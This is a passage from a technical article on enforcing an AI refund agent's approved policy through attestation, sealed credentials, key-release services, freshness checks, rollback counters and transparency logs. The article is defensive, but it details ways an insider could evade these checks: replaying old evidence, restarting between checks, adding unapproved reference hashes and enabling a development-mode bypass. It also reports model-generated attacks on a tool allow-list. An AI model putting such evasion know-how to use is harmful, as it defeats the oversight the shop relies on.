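On an SEV-SNP machine, generating a report on a workload with 12 small files took about 12 milliseconds, including 5 for the hardware's own report. The pre-verifier added 2.6 seconds to start-up. With 64 software builds running at once, Linux's file measurement slowed builds of the Linux kernel by 62 percent, because it recorded file accesses across the whole system. A refund agent opens far fewer files, so the shop would probably notice little difference.

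Galanou and colleagues criticise Parma's policy as static and limited to start-up. Their system can accept a new policy while the guest runs, which would suit system prompts that change every week. But the verifier then has to judge a history of changes instead of comparing one hash, and has to trust the guest's kernel to keep that history accurate. For a refund limit that changes twice a year, the fixed hash in HOST_DATA is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

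The recorder could also miss the change that matters most to the shop, because it hashes the files as they are when a verifier requests measurements. If the engine loaded a 2,000-euro policy an hour ago and the insider has since restored the approved file, the report will contain the approved hash. To detect this, the engine's loader would have to record the hash of the bytes it passes to the engine, as it would with a TPM. Galanou and colleagues also leave rollback attacks out of scope, so their evidence would not by itself reveal that someone had brought back an older, authorised policy.

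## Keeping the enforcement path closed until the check passes

A measurement records what a server loaded but does not block it. If the insider installs the 2,000-euro policy, the TPM can sign an accurate report, the verifier can reject that report, and the agent can still pay the 1,900-euro refund. The rejection stops the payment only if paying requires something the agent cannot get without passing the check.

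Some products leave that part to other software. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has a feature that compares its settings with written requirements and reports any differences. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the feature "does not enforce tool calls". It also produces an attestation hash, and OpenClaw recommends that a separate gateway or supervisor record this hash when it blocks or approves an action. Despite the name, no hardware signs the hash. The hash leaves out the time of the check, so the same state always gives the same value. The insider could save the hash from a clean check, change the settings and submit the saved hash later.

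### Three gates

The shop can make the agent wait in three ways, which differ mainly in who can get around them:

| Gate | If the check fails | Whom it stops | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy engine refuses to start | Nothing approves refund requests | An outsider who can change the stored policy | An administrator who removes the check or starts the agent without it |
| The TPM keeps the payment credential sealed | The agent may run but cannot log in to the payment system | An administrator who changes the policy or the loader before start-up | An administrator who copies the credential from memory after the TPM releases it |
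| A remote key service withholds the credential | The same | The same administrator, and it can also stop a server whose approval the shop has withdrawn | An administrator of the key service, or anyone with another copy of the credential |

The simplest gate is to refuse to start until the check passes, and the loader that checks the refund manifest already does this. This catches mistakes as well as tampering in the repository. But the insider administers the server and can edit the loader.

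Withholding the credential is stronger because the insider can force the agent to run but cannot make up the password or key that the payment system accepts.

### Sealing the payment credential

Sealing encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only when the machine is in a specified condition. TPM manuals call this condition a "policy", but this section uses "release condition" to avoid confusion with the shop's refund policy.

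To check the condition, the TPM opens a session with its own running digest, which starts at zero. The command TPM2_PolicyPCR adds the state of chosen registers to it:

session_new = H(session_old || command code || list of PCRs || hash of their values)

Whoever seals the credential attaches the session digest that an approved server would produce. To unseal it, the server must produce the same digest in a new session. If the server has measured an altered refund policy into one of the listed registers, the digest will not match and the TPM will not unseal the credential.

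The code for this command in TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014) returns an error if the registers do not match the values the caller supplied. It also returns an error if the registers have changed since an earlier check in the same session, so a server cannot pass part of the check in one state and the rest in another.

Fixed values are awkward in practice. A routine kernel update changes the registers, and the agent then loses its credential until someone seals it again. Arch Linux's *tpm2_policypcr(1)* describes the PCR check as a building block for larger conditions, and TPM2_PolicyAuthorize is the one that solves this problem. It ties the credential to an approver's public key, and the approver can then sign new states as they arise. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*, the manual for a set of command-line tools, gives the full sequence. For the shop it would go like this:

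1. The approver creates a signing key, and the TPM calculates a digest that depends on the public half.
2. The shop seals the payment credential with that digest attached.
3. The approver works out the session digest that TPM2_PolicyPCR would produce on a server with the approved software and refund policy, and signs it.
4. When the server starts, the TPM verifies the approver's signature and issues a ticket to confirm it.
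5. The server opens a session and runs TPM2_PolicyPCR, which adds the actual register values.
6. TPM2_PolicyAuthorize checks the ticket and compares the session digest with the signed one. If they match, it replaces the session digest with the one from step 1.
7. The TPM compares this result with the digest attached to the credential, and unseals it.

A new refund limit then requires only a new signature in step 3. The approver's key can be in an HSM, like the key that signs the policy. openSUSE, a Linux distribution, already unlocks encrypted disks using signed expected values. Planas (2026) explains in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* that a file on the boot partition holds these values and a signature. The insider can edit such a file but cannot sign the new contents.

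What the gate protects depends on which registers the condition lists. A condition that lists only PCR 7 would check that Secure Boot is on, but would release the credential whatever the server's refund limit. PCR 10 can cover the policy file, but its value varies even between identical servers, so the approver cannot predict it in step 3. The shop could instead package the refund policy with the kernel, so that systemd-stub measures both into PCR 11.

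The approver's signature also does not expire. If the approver signed a state containing version 40 of the policy, with its 300-euro limit, a server that goes back to version 40 can still unseal the credential. Preventing this requires an additional condition, such as a counter in the TPM.

### Extending a register after unsealing

After the server starts, its registers still hold the approved values, so any program with access to the TPM could repeat the last four steps and obtain its own copy of the credential.

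*Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on encrypted disks. The attacker replaces a machine's disk with another that has the same identifier, which is public. The machine starts its approved firmware and kernel, and the TPM releases the disk key. That key does not open the substitute disk, so the start-up program prompts for a password. The attacker enters the substitute disk's password, and the machine continues starting from that disk. A program on the disk then requests the original key, and the TPM unseals it again because no register has changed.

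The usual defence is to extend one of the listed registers as soon as the rightful program has its secret. Every later request then fails until the machine restarts. systemd extends PCR 11 with a fixed word at each stage of start-up, including "enter-initrd" when the temporary start-up file system begins to run and "leave-initrd" just before the machine switches to its main one. If the shop seals the credential to the state after "enter-initrd", nothing can unseal it after the switch.

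systemd can also extend PCR 15 with a value derived from the disk's key. The release condition then requires PCR 15 to be zero, which it no longer is once a disk has been opened. Planas explains why openSUSE did not rely on this. Its update tool must unseal a recovery PIN while the system is running, and would have had to ask the user for it each time. openSUSE instead compares PCR 15 with a predicted value just before the switch and stops the start-up if they differ.

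This protection is easy to leave half-configured. In Fedora's *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, a user complains that systemd accepts PCR 15 in a release condition without warning that nothing is measured into it by default. The register then stays at zero, so the condition still matches after start-up, when it was supposed to fail.

The refund agent's loader should therefore check the policy, unseal the credential, extend the register and only then start the agent. An administrator who logs in later cannot unseal the credential from the TPM, but may still be able to read it in the gateway's memory. A PIN would help against the disk attack, but someone would have to type it every time the server restarted.

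### Releasing the credential from another machine

A TPM on the server cannot detect that the shop withdrew its approval an hour ago, but a key service running elsewhere can check each request against the current rules. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes one such service, Azure Key Vault, which releases a key to a confidential virtual machine only after attestation.

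The customer creates a key in an HSM and attaches a release policy, a list of claims that the machine must satisfy. The machine sends its hardware report to Microsoft's attestation service and receives a signed token. Key Vault compares the token's claims with the release policy. If they match, it encrypts the key with a public key from the token. The requesting machine protects the matching private key, so an insider who intercepts the response cannot read it on another computer.

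This key must be exportable because it is meant to leave the HSM under controlled conditions, whereas the shop wants its policy-signing key to be non-exportable. Microsoft says release policies apply to keys, not stored passwords, so the shop would encrypt its payment password with the released key.

Microsoft's example release policy would be too weak for the refund agent because it requires only that the machine use AMD SEV-SNP and that Azure consider it compliant. A virtual machine with a 2,000-euro limit meets both conditions, so if the insider can start one under an identity allowed to request the key, that machine will receive it. The example's token covers PCRs 0 to 7, none of which would normally contain the refund policy, and its HOST_DATA field is all zeros. With Azure's confidential containers, the shop could close this gap by requiring HOST_DATA to equal the hash of the approved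 execution policy.

In the example, somebody who administers the vault could also loosen the release policy, release the key and restore the old text. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which describes a similar gate for model weights, lists a compromised key-release administrator and a malicious guest image among the threats it does not cover. The shop gains little from a remote gate if the insider administers both the agent's server and the key service.

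Weight Custody Manifests, a draft open specification, applies the same idea to a company's confidential model running on a customer's machines. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an exchange in which a key broker issues a single-use challenge and the server returns evidence bound to both that challenge and a temporary public key. The broker encrypts the model key to that public key, so a machine that relays another server's evidence cannot decrypt the model key. The broker also fixes in advance which manifest it accepts, because an attacker could otherwise supply their own validly signed manifest with looser conditions.

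In the article's demonstration, the broker released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The test used synthetic evidence and no protected hardware, so it supports only the broker's decision rule. The same protocol could release a refund credential, since the broker's decision does not depend on what the key opens.

### Leases, and what an outage costs

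A system fails closed if it blocks actions whenever it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it lets them through. Failing closed is right for large refunds, but a broken verifier can then stop an honest agent.

Released credentials create the opposite problem. Suppose the key service gives the server a permanent payment password under version 40, and the shop then approves version 41 with the lower limit. The server can keep version 40, and the password will still work until the shop changes it at the payment system. Azure's attestation tokens leave a similar but smaller gap. Microsoft says they last eight hours, so a server can obtain a token in the morning, load a different policy and present the token in the afternoon. The token's expiry does not affect a key that Key Vault has already released.

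Microsoft's guidance *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating each release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Under Weight Custody Manifests, a server that fails to renew in time must stop serving and erase its key. But a server under the insider's control could ignore that instruction, so the payment system should also reject expired credentials.

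The length of a credential's lease affects how long a verifier outage stops refunds. Suppose each credential lasts 60 minutes and the server renews it every 15. If the verifier fails, the agent can continue for 45 to 60 minutes, depending on when the credential was last renewed. A two-hour outage therefore stops refunds for 60 to 75 minutes. At one refund a minute, 60 to 75 customers wait or go to a member of staff. A longer lease would reduce that number, but it would also give an insider who altered the policy just after a renewal more time to use the old credential.

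The shop can reduce this conflict by treating a failed check differently from a missing one. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the key service to report "release, deny, or dependency error", along with the policy version. The payment system should cancel the existing credential at once on a denial, but it can let the lease run out on a dependency error, such as a verifier outage. The insider might imitate an outage by blocking the server's evidence, so if the verifier is working and only this server has stopped sending evidence, the payment system should treat that as a denial.

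Renewal can detect a new policy only if loading that policy changes the evidence. Asking for a confidential virtual machine's launch measurement every 15 minutes will not reveal a newly loaded policy, though it does let the shop withdraw approval from an old version. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* states that attestation at launch is well established but that continuous attestation at run time "remains largely undefined".

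Products differ in how they respond when a check cannot finish. The device agent for Bifrost, an AI gateway, fails closed if its server cannot issue new trust material, according to Bifrost. Under Cisco's *Hot reload*, DefenseClaw keeps serving with the previous policy if a reload fails. That is sensible when the new file contains a typing error, but less so when the shop is urgently lowering a limit, because an insider can keep the old limit in force by damaging the new file.

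Failing closed also annoys people, who then try to remove it. A Red Hat bug report describes confidential containers that fail to start when the customer supplies no agent policy. The reporter expected the default policy to apply. If that default were the permissive one that Red Hat warns against in production, this convenient fix would make the system fail open.

Microsoft advises sites without a reliable connection to keep verification and enforcement local, and to defer or revalidate risky operations when the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. A disconnected branch of the shop could keep answering questions about lost parcels but queue the refunds.

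### A second copy of the credential

All of these gates work only if the agent has no other way to pay. Suppose a developer put the payment password in a settings file two years ago, and a backup of that file still exists. Even if the key service correctly refuses the altered server every time, the insider can copy the old password from the backup and pay the 1,900 euros, because the payment system accepts a valid login wherever the password came from.

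Under the principle of complete mediation, every action passes through the check, with no exceptions for old routes or emergencies. The shop should create a new credential inside the key service, cancel all earlier ones, and then test whether a machine outside the gate can still pay a refund. It should also restrict network access so that only the gateway can reach the payment system. Microsoft recommends binding each credential to the approved runtime and to a limited set of actions, because "otherwise, evidence does not enforce trust".

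Limiting the credential's powers may be the most worthwhile measure. If the payment provider can cap refunds under this credential at 200 euros, nobody can use a stolen copy to refund 1,900 euros, whatever the agent's server has loaded. For a single numerical limit, the cap could replace much of the attestation, though the shop must then control who can change the cap. A provider is unlikely to support rules that depend on the customer's history or on what the agent has just read.

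A gateway can apply those more detailed rules. Microsoft calls it a deterministic mediator outside the model that allows only listed actions, limits their arguments and frequency, and releases credentials only for approved actions. A frequency limit would also stop the agent from paying ten refunds of 190 euros to the customer who persuades it. For irreversible or high-consequence actions, Microsoft adds independent approval or a fail-safe, because a permitted action can still be unsafe.

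An agent's host also needs to check tool servers before the agent uses them. The MCP standard lets each server supply its own list of tools, and a typical agent can use everything on that list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds two checks on the agent's side. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of data it may handle. The host first verifies the signature against a set of trusted keys, which the strict edition locks at start-up. It then allows only the tools that its operator has listed for that server, and blocks any other request before it reaches the network. The agent cannot use an unregistered server.

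Metere's software has a strict edition that blocks a server after a failed check and an open edition that warns and lets the host proceed. The open edition still records the check as failed, so the warning is useful to an auditor even though it does not block the server. Google's mail server publishes no signed statement, so Metere uses a signed extension on the host's side to register that server and its permitted tools.

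Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct tool names intended to slip past the list, along with 14,378 forged statements. The software denied them all and made no network writes. The denials are unsurprising, because the gate requires an exact name and a valid signature, and the model had no signing key. The adversarial tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which failed to tie a signed statement to the server's address. They did not cover an attack by the shop's insider, since Metere assumes that the host and its trusted keys are sound. Metere leaves revoking a statement before its signer's key expires to future work.

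### The cMCP gateway

cMCP, the gateway that checks agents' tool calls inside a TEE, brings many of these choices together. PyPI (2026) dates its version 0.2.0 to June 12, and the project had changed several parts of its documentation by October:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the gateway measures at start-up | The policy files | Its installed code, the policy files and the configuration |
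| Where it looks for hardware, in order | SEV-SNP, TDX, TPM | Azure confidential virtual machine, TPM, SEV-SNP, TDX |
| If it finds none | It falls back to software | It refuses to start unless the operator sets `CMCP_DEV_MODE=1` |
| How a new policy takes effect | A restart, with timed reloading off | A restart or a reload, which triggers a new attestation |

The measurement now includes the configuration, so it changes when the mode is switched from enforcing to advisory, which the June design did not detect. The project's October documentation recommends advisory mode for tuning a new policy and silent mode for collecting a baseline. In either mode, the gate does not block any of the refund agent's actions.

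A verifier can still miss the change, because the policy hash in TRACE, the project's signed session record, does not cover the mode. The verification command's documented options let a user specify the expected hashes of the policy and the tool catalogue, but not of the configuration. The shop would have to compare the full measurement itself.

The gateway puts its digest in the report data on SEV-SNP and TDX, and in an extendable NV index on a TPM. Because the gateway measures its own code in each case, an altered gateway could report the digest of the unaltered one, as the dishonest loader did. The launch measurement or an earlier program must therefore cover the gateway too. On a TPM, the verifier must also confirm that nobody has deleted and re-created the index.

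Under the June documentation, if an insider disabled the TPM on an ordinary server, the gateway would still have run in software mode. By October, the gateway would refuse to start on that server. But the insider can still start it without hardware evidence by setting `CMCP_DEV_MODE=1`. No local rule can prevent this on a server the insider administers. A remote key service can prevent it by withholding the payment credential unless it receives a hardware report.

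Automatic selection can also choose hardware with lower assurance. The gateway uses the first hardware it finds, and it now tries the TPM before SEV-SNP. On a confidential virtual machine outside Azure that also has a virtual TPM, it would choose the TPM, which the project rates as medium assurance, over SEV-SNP, which it rates as high. The shop's configuration should name the hardware to use.

Evidence from the gateway stays valid for 24 hours by default, which is a long time for a refund agent. After that, the gateway can fail closed or only warn, and the reference configuration sets it to fail closed. Reloading the policy produces new evidence sooner, but unless the payment system checks it, the agent will use its existing credential under the new limit. If the operator has fixed the policy's expected hash and also turned on timed reloading, the gateway will not start. This is sensible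 because a fixed hash permits only one policy.

In development mode, the sample set-up in version 0.3.0 could create a gateway that accepted requests from any machine on the network without a password. If the gateway had held the shop's payment credential, anyone on that network could have requested refunds through it, though only within whatever policy it enforced. From version 0.4.0, the gateway accepts requests without a password only from its own machine.

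In July, *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) reported that the project had tested its AMD and Intel verifiers on real hardware evidence, one report from Azure and one from Google Cloud, but had not yet validated the TPM path in the same way. The October documentation lists TPMs as supported but mentions no such test. Anyone planning to use cMCP with a TPM should therefore test it themselves with a valid quote, an old quote and an altered policy.

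The gateway checks only the calls that reach it. The agent's developer has to direct the agent to the gateway, and the project's sandbox for confining an agent on Linux is still experimental. The evidence also does not cover the refund tool behind the gateway, so cMCP would not reveal a tool that pays more than the approved amount. Siddique describes attesting tool servers as later work.

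## Checking that the policy is the approved one and the current one

A key service holds the refund agent's payment credential and relies on the verifier's verdict to decide whether to release it. The verifier compares the measured policy with the approved one and checks that the evidence and the policy version are both current. An insider who can interfere with these checks can obtain the credential for a server running a policy with a 2,000-euro limit, even if all the hardware works correctly.

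### Where reference values come from

Birkholz and colleagues use the term "reference value provider" for the party that tells the verifier which measurements to accept. The shop needs several providers, because the people who approve refund limits do not know the correct hash of the server's firmware.

| Measured item | Who can supply the reference value | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
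| Server firmware | The manufacturer | The manufacturer's signature on the value |
| Kernel and policy engine | The supplier that built them | The supplier's signature, or a second build from the same source code |
| Loader | The shop's developers | A second build by another developer |
| Refund policy and gateway settings | The shop's approvers | The approvers' signature on the manifest |

A common shortcut is to start one server and use its measurements as the reference. Sokolov's first experiment did this, which is reasonable for an emulator on one workstation. At the shop, however, the insider might have changed the limit on that server before it was measured. The verifier would then accept the altered policy everywhere and reject the approved one.

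An attacker who controls the list of reference values can get an unapproved file accepted without forging a signature, replacing the loader or restoring the old file before the next check. The insider computes the hash of the 2,000-euro file and adds it to the list. The server then loads the file openly, the TPM signs an accurate quote, and the hash matches. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the integrity of the process is compromised if an attacker can modify reference values or the rules for judging evidence.

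The safest arrangement is for the verifier to check the signed manifest's signature with a pinned key and take the policy hashes from the manifest, so that nobody types them into the list. Adding a reference value then requires the same approvals as changing the limit. The verifier's administrator could still replace its program or its pinned key, so someone else should administer the agent's server.

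### One hash, a list or a signed set

The simplest rule accepts only one value, such as the final value of a register that covers the kernel, the engine and the policy. Like a credential sealed to fixed register values, this rule stops working after every update. If a kernel update stops refunds, someone has to enter a new reference value under pressure. The quickest fix is to copy whatever value the server now reports, which could reflect an altered policy.

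A list of permitted values avoids the interruption, but it grows quickly if it holds final register values. Suppose a register covers four components, and the shop accepts two versions of each while it updates its servers. The list then needs 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 values, or 81 with three versions of each. If the verifier instead replays the event log and checks each component separately, it needs only 8 hashes for two versions or 12 for three.

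Birkholz and colleagues list four kinds of comparison that a verifier can make. For the refund agent they might look like this:

| Comparison | Example |
|---|---|
| Equality with a reference value | The policy's hash is the approved hash |
| A range | The policy's version is at least 7 |
| Membership in a set | The firmware's hash is one of three approved hashes |
| Comparison with another claim | The policy requires engine version 3, and the server reports engine version 3 |

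Separate lists can allow combinations that nobody has tested. In the 2016 Secure Boot flaw, Microsoft had signed both the old boot managers and the new supplemental policies, but together they removed a protection. The shop can prevent such a combination by signing a set of values that belong together, such as policy 7 with engine 3.2 or 3.3 and loader 5. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a common format for passing reference values to a verifier.

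Someone also has to remove old values. If the shop accepts policies 6 and 7 during a half-hour changeover and then forgets to remove the value for 6, the insider can go back to policy 6 and still match an accepted value. An expiry time on each entry makes removal automatic.

### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

A matching measurement may come from last week. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when a server produced its evidence:

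| Method | What the server includes | What the method requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | An unpredictable number from the verifier | An extra message for each check, and a record of the nonces sent | It dates the signature, not the measurement |
| Timestamp | The time on a clock | A synchronised clock that the insider cannot set | Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock |
| Epoch identifier | A value that a distributor sends to everyone at intervals | A distributor and protected delivery | An attacker who delays the values can make old evidence seem fresh |

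If the verifier sends a nonce at 9:00:00 and receives a quote containing it at 9:00:02, the TPM must have signed the quote between those times. The protocol has to include a nonce, and the verifier has to check that the nonce in the quote matches the one it sent. WhatsApp's private AI service at one point did not include a nonce, and Veraison's sample code failed to check for a match.

A timestamp avoids the extra message but depends on the clock. Suppose the insider controls a server's clock and, on Monday, sets it to Thursday while the approved policy is running. The server then produces evidence dated Thursday, which the insider saves. On Thursday, the insider loads the 2,000-euro policy and presents the saved evidence. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs can reach only a clock outside the protected area, so the time they read is not trustworthy.

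Epoch identifiers suit a company with thousands of servers, because the verifier does not need to store a separate nonce for each one. But messages take time to arrive, so the verifier has to accept a few recent identifiers. If the distributor sends a new one every minute and delivery can take three minutes, the verifier might accept the last four. An attacker who keeps new identifiers from reaching the verifier can lengthen that period and pass off old evidence as current. The shop has only one agent and one verifier, so it should use nonces.

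None of these methods makes the measurement itself recent. In a draft on the freshness of evidence, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) explains that a new nonce does not mean the server has collected the other claims again. A boot loader's measurement, for instance, normally changes only when someone updates the boot loader.

Birkholz and colleagues give a formula for the age of a measured value:

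age = (time of verdict − time the verifier sent the nonce) + (time of evidence − time of measurement)

The verifier can time the first part on its own clock but has to trust the server for the second. If the server measured the refund policy at 3:00:00, produced evidence at 9:00:02 in reply to a nonce sent at 9:00:00, and received a verdict at 9:00:03, the formula gives 3 seconds plus 6 hours and 2 seconds. A six-hour-old measurement in a TPM register can still be useful because software cannot erase it, but it does not reveal changes during those six hours that no program measured, such as an edit to the limit in memory.

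### How long a change can go unseen

The cMCP gateway treats its evidence as valid for 24 hours by default. Suppose the verifier asks for new evidence only when the old evidence expires, and the insider changes the policy at a random moment. The change would go unseen until the next check, which is 12 hours away on average. At one improper refund of 1,900 euros an hour, the shop would lose an average of 22,800 euros. Checking every 15 minutes would reduce the average delay to 7.5 minutes.

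This calculation assumes that the next check can detect the change. If the insider edits the limit in memory and no program measures it again, more frequent checks make no difference.

The insider can also make a change just after a daily check, when nearly 24 hours remain before the next one. If the insider can undo it in that time without leaving a trace, the verifier may never detect it. A one-hour change at a random time has a 1 in 24 chance, about 4 percent, of coinciding with a daily check, but an insider who knows the schedule can reduce that chance to zero. Randomising the check times, while still checking about once a day, restores the 4 percent. Checks every 15 minutes would fall within any one-hour change, so shortening the interval helps much more than randomising it. MITRE's draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) has a section on choosing this interval.

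Validity periods also add up. If a server uses 23-hour-old evidence to obtain a payment credential that lasts another hour, the agent can make its last payment 24 hours after anyone examined the server. The payment service should therefore limit the age of both the evidence and the verdict when it pays a refund.

### Restarts between two checks

Linux's measurement list helps to detect a temporary change, because it keeps the hash of an altered policy after someone restores the approved one. A restart clears both the list and the TPM's registers, which gives the insider a way to hide the change:

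1. At 10:00 the server passes a check with the approved policy.
2. At 10:05 the insider restarts it with the 2,000-euro policy, and the agent pays the refund.
3. At 10:12 the insider restarts it with the approved policy.
4. At 10:15 the server passes the next check.

Both quotes contain the right nonce and measurements, but each also includes the number of times the TPM has reset. If that count was 57 at 10:00 and 59 at 10:15, a verifier that stored the earlier number can detect the two resets and check whether they were planned. A second counter counts how many times the machine has resumed from a suspended state, and it returns to zero at a full reset.

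The reset count does not show what ran between the checks, so it works best as an alarm. The payment service can also refuse a credential it issued before the latest restart. In the example above, the insider's server would then need to pass a new check before paying anything.

### Rejecting an older signed policy

Fresh evidence can accurately describe an outdated policy. Suppose the shop signed version 6 of the refund policy, which set a limit of 2,000 euros, and later replaced it with version 7, which lowered the limit to 200 euros. The signature on version 6 is still valid. If the insider restores version 6, the server can answer a new nonce with an accurate report of the old file.

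| | Server has version 7 | Server has version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| New nonce in the quote | Accept | Reject because the policy is out of date |
| Last week's nonce in the quote | Reject because the server may have changed since | Reject for both reasons |

A monotonic counter, which can only go up, lets the server remember that it has moved on. A TPM can keep one in its non-volatile memory, so it survives a restart. The loader uses it as follows:

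1. The counter holds 6 when version 7 arrives.
2. The loader checks the signature and confirms that 7 is not below 6.
3. The engine loads version 7 successfully, and the loader raises the counter to 7.
4. The insider restores version 6 and restarts the server.
5. The loader finds that 6 is below 7 and refuses to load the policy, although its signature is valid.

The order of step 3 matters because if the loader raised the counter first and version 7 turned out to be damaged, the server would have no policy it could accept. The shop should also restrict who can raise the counter, because an insider who raised it to 1,000 would lock out every legitimate policy. Deleting the counter and creating it again does not reset it, because a new TPM counter starts no lower than any earlier counter on the same TPM. The loader therefore has to record the counter's starting value and count versions from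 there.

An altered loader could skip the comparison, so the shop can have the TPM make it instead by adding the counter to the condition for unsealing the payment credential. For version 6, the approver signs a condition that requires both the expected register values and a counter of at most 6. Once the counter reaches 7, the TPM will not unseal the credential for a server in the version 6 state.

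A counter on one machine does not protect a new one. The insider could set up another server, whose TPM has no record of version 7, and install version 6 there. The remote verifier should therefore keep its own minimum version and apply it to every server. A shop that can always reach a verifier may not need a local counter as well. The local counter is more useful for a branch that has to work offline. AMD's SEV-SNP gives a guest no counter that survives a restart, so a confidential virtual machine running on it has to rely on an outside service for one.

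If version 7 has a serious mistake, the shop may want its old rules back. It should sign them again as version 8 rather than lower the minimum to 6, which would make every attack that uses version 6 possible again.

### BlackLotus

BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that runs before the operating system), used the same weakness against Windows. Criminals offered it on underground forums for $5,000 from at least October 2022. In a March 2023 analysis, the security company ESET described it as the first publicly known bootkit that could get past Secure Boot, even on fully updated Windows 11 machines.

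A January 2022 update from Microsoft had already fixed the flaw that BlackLotus exploited. The update gave machines a new boot manager but did not make them reject the old one, so BlackLotus installed its own copy of the old one. The firmware found Microsoft's valid signature on that copy and ran it. The attacker could then exploit the flaw and switch off protections such as Microsoft's antivirus software. Installing BlackLotus required administrator rights or physical access, and the shop's insider has administrator rights.

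Revoking the old boot managers was difficult because installation discs and backups also relied on them, as slipstream had pointed out in 2016. When Microsoft issued further protection in May 2023, it left the revocations off by default. It later gave its boot manager a secure version number. Newer boot managers compare their number with one stored in the firmware and refuse to run if theirs is lower. Older boot managers don't make this check, so Microsoft also has to revoke the certificate their signatures depend on.

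The shop's loader could have this problem. If the first loader did not check the counter, the insider could restore that loader together with version 6 of the policy. The old loader's hash would reveal it, just as the hash that measured boot records in PCR 4 reveals an old Windows boot manager. But the verifier would reject the old hash only if someone had removed it from the list of reference values.

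### Transparency logs

The shop can sign two manifests for the same version. It could show an auditor version 7, with the 200-euro limit, and give its servers another validly signed file, also marked version 7, with a limit of 2,000 euros. The auditor's and the servers' checks would both pass. The shop's own list of reference values cannot rule this out, because the threat comes from the shop itself.

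A transparency log is a public list to which anyone can check that its keeper only adds entries. The usual design is a tree of hashes. With four entries, a, b, c and d, the log computes:

root = H( H(H(a) || H(b)) || H(H(c) || H(d)) )

The log signs this root. To show an auditor that entry c is in the log, it supplies H(d) and H(H(a) || H(b)). The auditor hashes c, combines the hash with those two values and compares the result with the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only 20 hashes for about a million entries. A similar proof shows that a later root includes all the earlier entries in their original order.

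If the payment service accepts only policies that are in the log, the shop has to publish the hash of its 2,000-euro file before any server can use it. The auditor can then ask why the log holds two files marked version 7. The shop might persuade the log's keeper to show the auditor one tree and the payment service another. The two trees would have different signed roots for the same number of entries, and anyone holding both roots could prove that the keeper had cheated. To catch this, the auditor and the payment service must compare roots, or independent witnesses must do it for them. Someone must also monitor the log's entries, or a bad policy could be recorded there unnoticed.

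Publishing a hash can also reveal a short policy. Someone who knows the rest of the refund file could hash it with every whole-number limit from 1 to 10,000 in well under a second and see which result matches the published hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to the file and showing that value only to auditors.

Organisations can also log what agents do. In an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, an "evidence custodian" independent of the agent's operator keeps an append-only chain of agents' records and issues a receipt for each one. This makes records hard to change later, but the operator could still leave out an embarrassing one. The payment service could require the custodian's receipt before paying any refund, so that a missing record would stop the payment.

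### The TRACE record

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to put most of these checks into one signed record. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute and introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on August 25 that it had taken over the specification to give it neutral governance. cMCP is the reference implementation of TRACE.

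AgenTrust's *TRACE*, the project's package page, contains an example from version 0.1 for an agent that processes payments. These fields matter most to the refund policy:

| Field | Value in the example | What the payment service should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | TRACE version 0.1 | Reject versions it does not support |
| `iat` | The time of issue | Reject a record that is too old |
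| `policy.bundle_hash` | A SHA-256 hash | Compare it with the approved hash |
| `policy.enforcement_mode` | `enforce` | Reject anything else |
| `policy.version` | 1.2.0 | Compare it with the minimum version |
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | Check the hardware's report and compare the measurement |
| `appraisal` | `affirming`, with the verifier's address | Confirm that a verifier it trusts reached this verdict |
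| `transparency` | The address of a log entry | Check that the log contains the record |

The policy hash would change if the insider altered the limit, but not if the insider put the gateway in advisory mode. The separate enforcement field would show the change of mode, provided someone checks it. cMCP's verification command has documented options for the expected policy hash and the record's maximum age, but none for the mode, so the shop would have to add that check. Because the gateway's software writes this field, the recorded mode is only as reliable as the measurement of that software.

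The word "affirming" comes from IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft format meant to make verdicts about different kinds of hardware comparable. Sokolov explains that the draft has four levels: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. "None" means that the verifier reached no conclusion, so the payment service should not treat it as a pass. Out-of-date evidence is a separate matter and has no level of its own. In the TRACE example, the appraisal field contains the verdict and two addresses but no signature from the verifier, so the payment service should get the signed verdict from the verifier or judge the hardware report itself.

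The example has a time of issue but no nonce, so a record like it cannot show that the server answered today's request. Its dates also disagree, since the `iat` value converts to June 23, 2025, and the log entry's address contains June 23, 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the sample, but a verifier with a 24-hour limit would reject the record.

According to AgenTrust, an auditor can check a record without contacting its issuer. This is convenient for reviewing last month's refunds but less suitable for deciding whether to pay one now, because no stored record can show that the shop withdrew the policy an hour ago. cMCP normally produces one record per session, although operators can choose one per call. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes the policy hash as the hash of the files loaded at start-up, so the shop should test what the record contains when the policy reloads during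 a session.

By October, the gateway's documentation listed the profile as version 0.2. The new identifier also uses a different web domain from version 0.1's, so a verifier that accepts only the exact June identifier will reject newer records.

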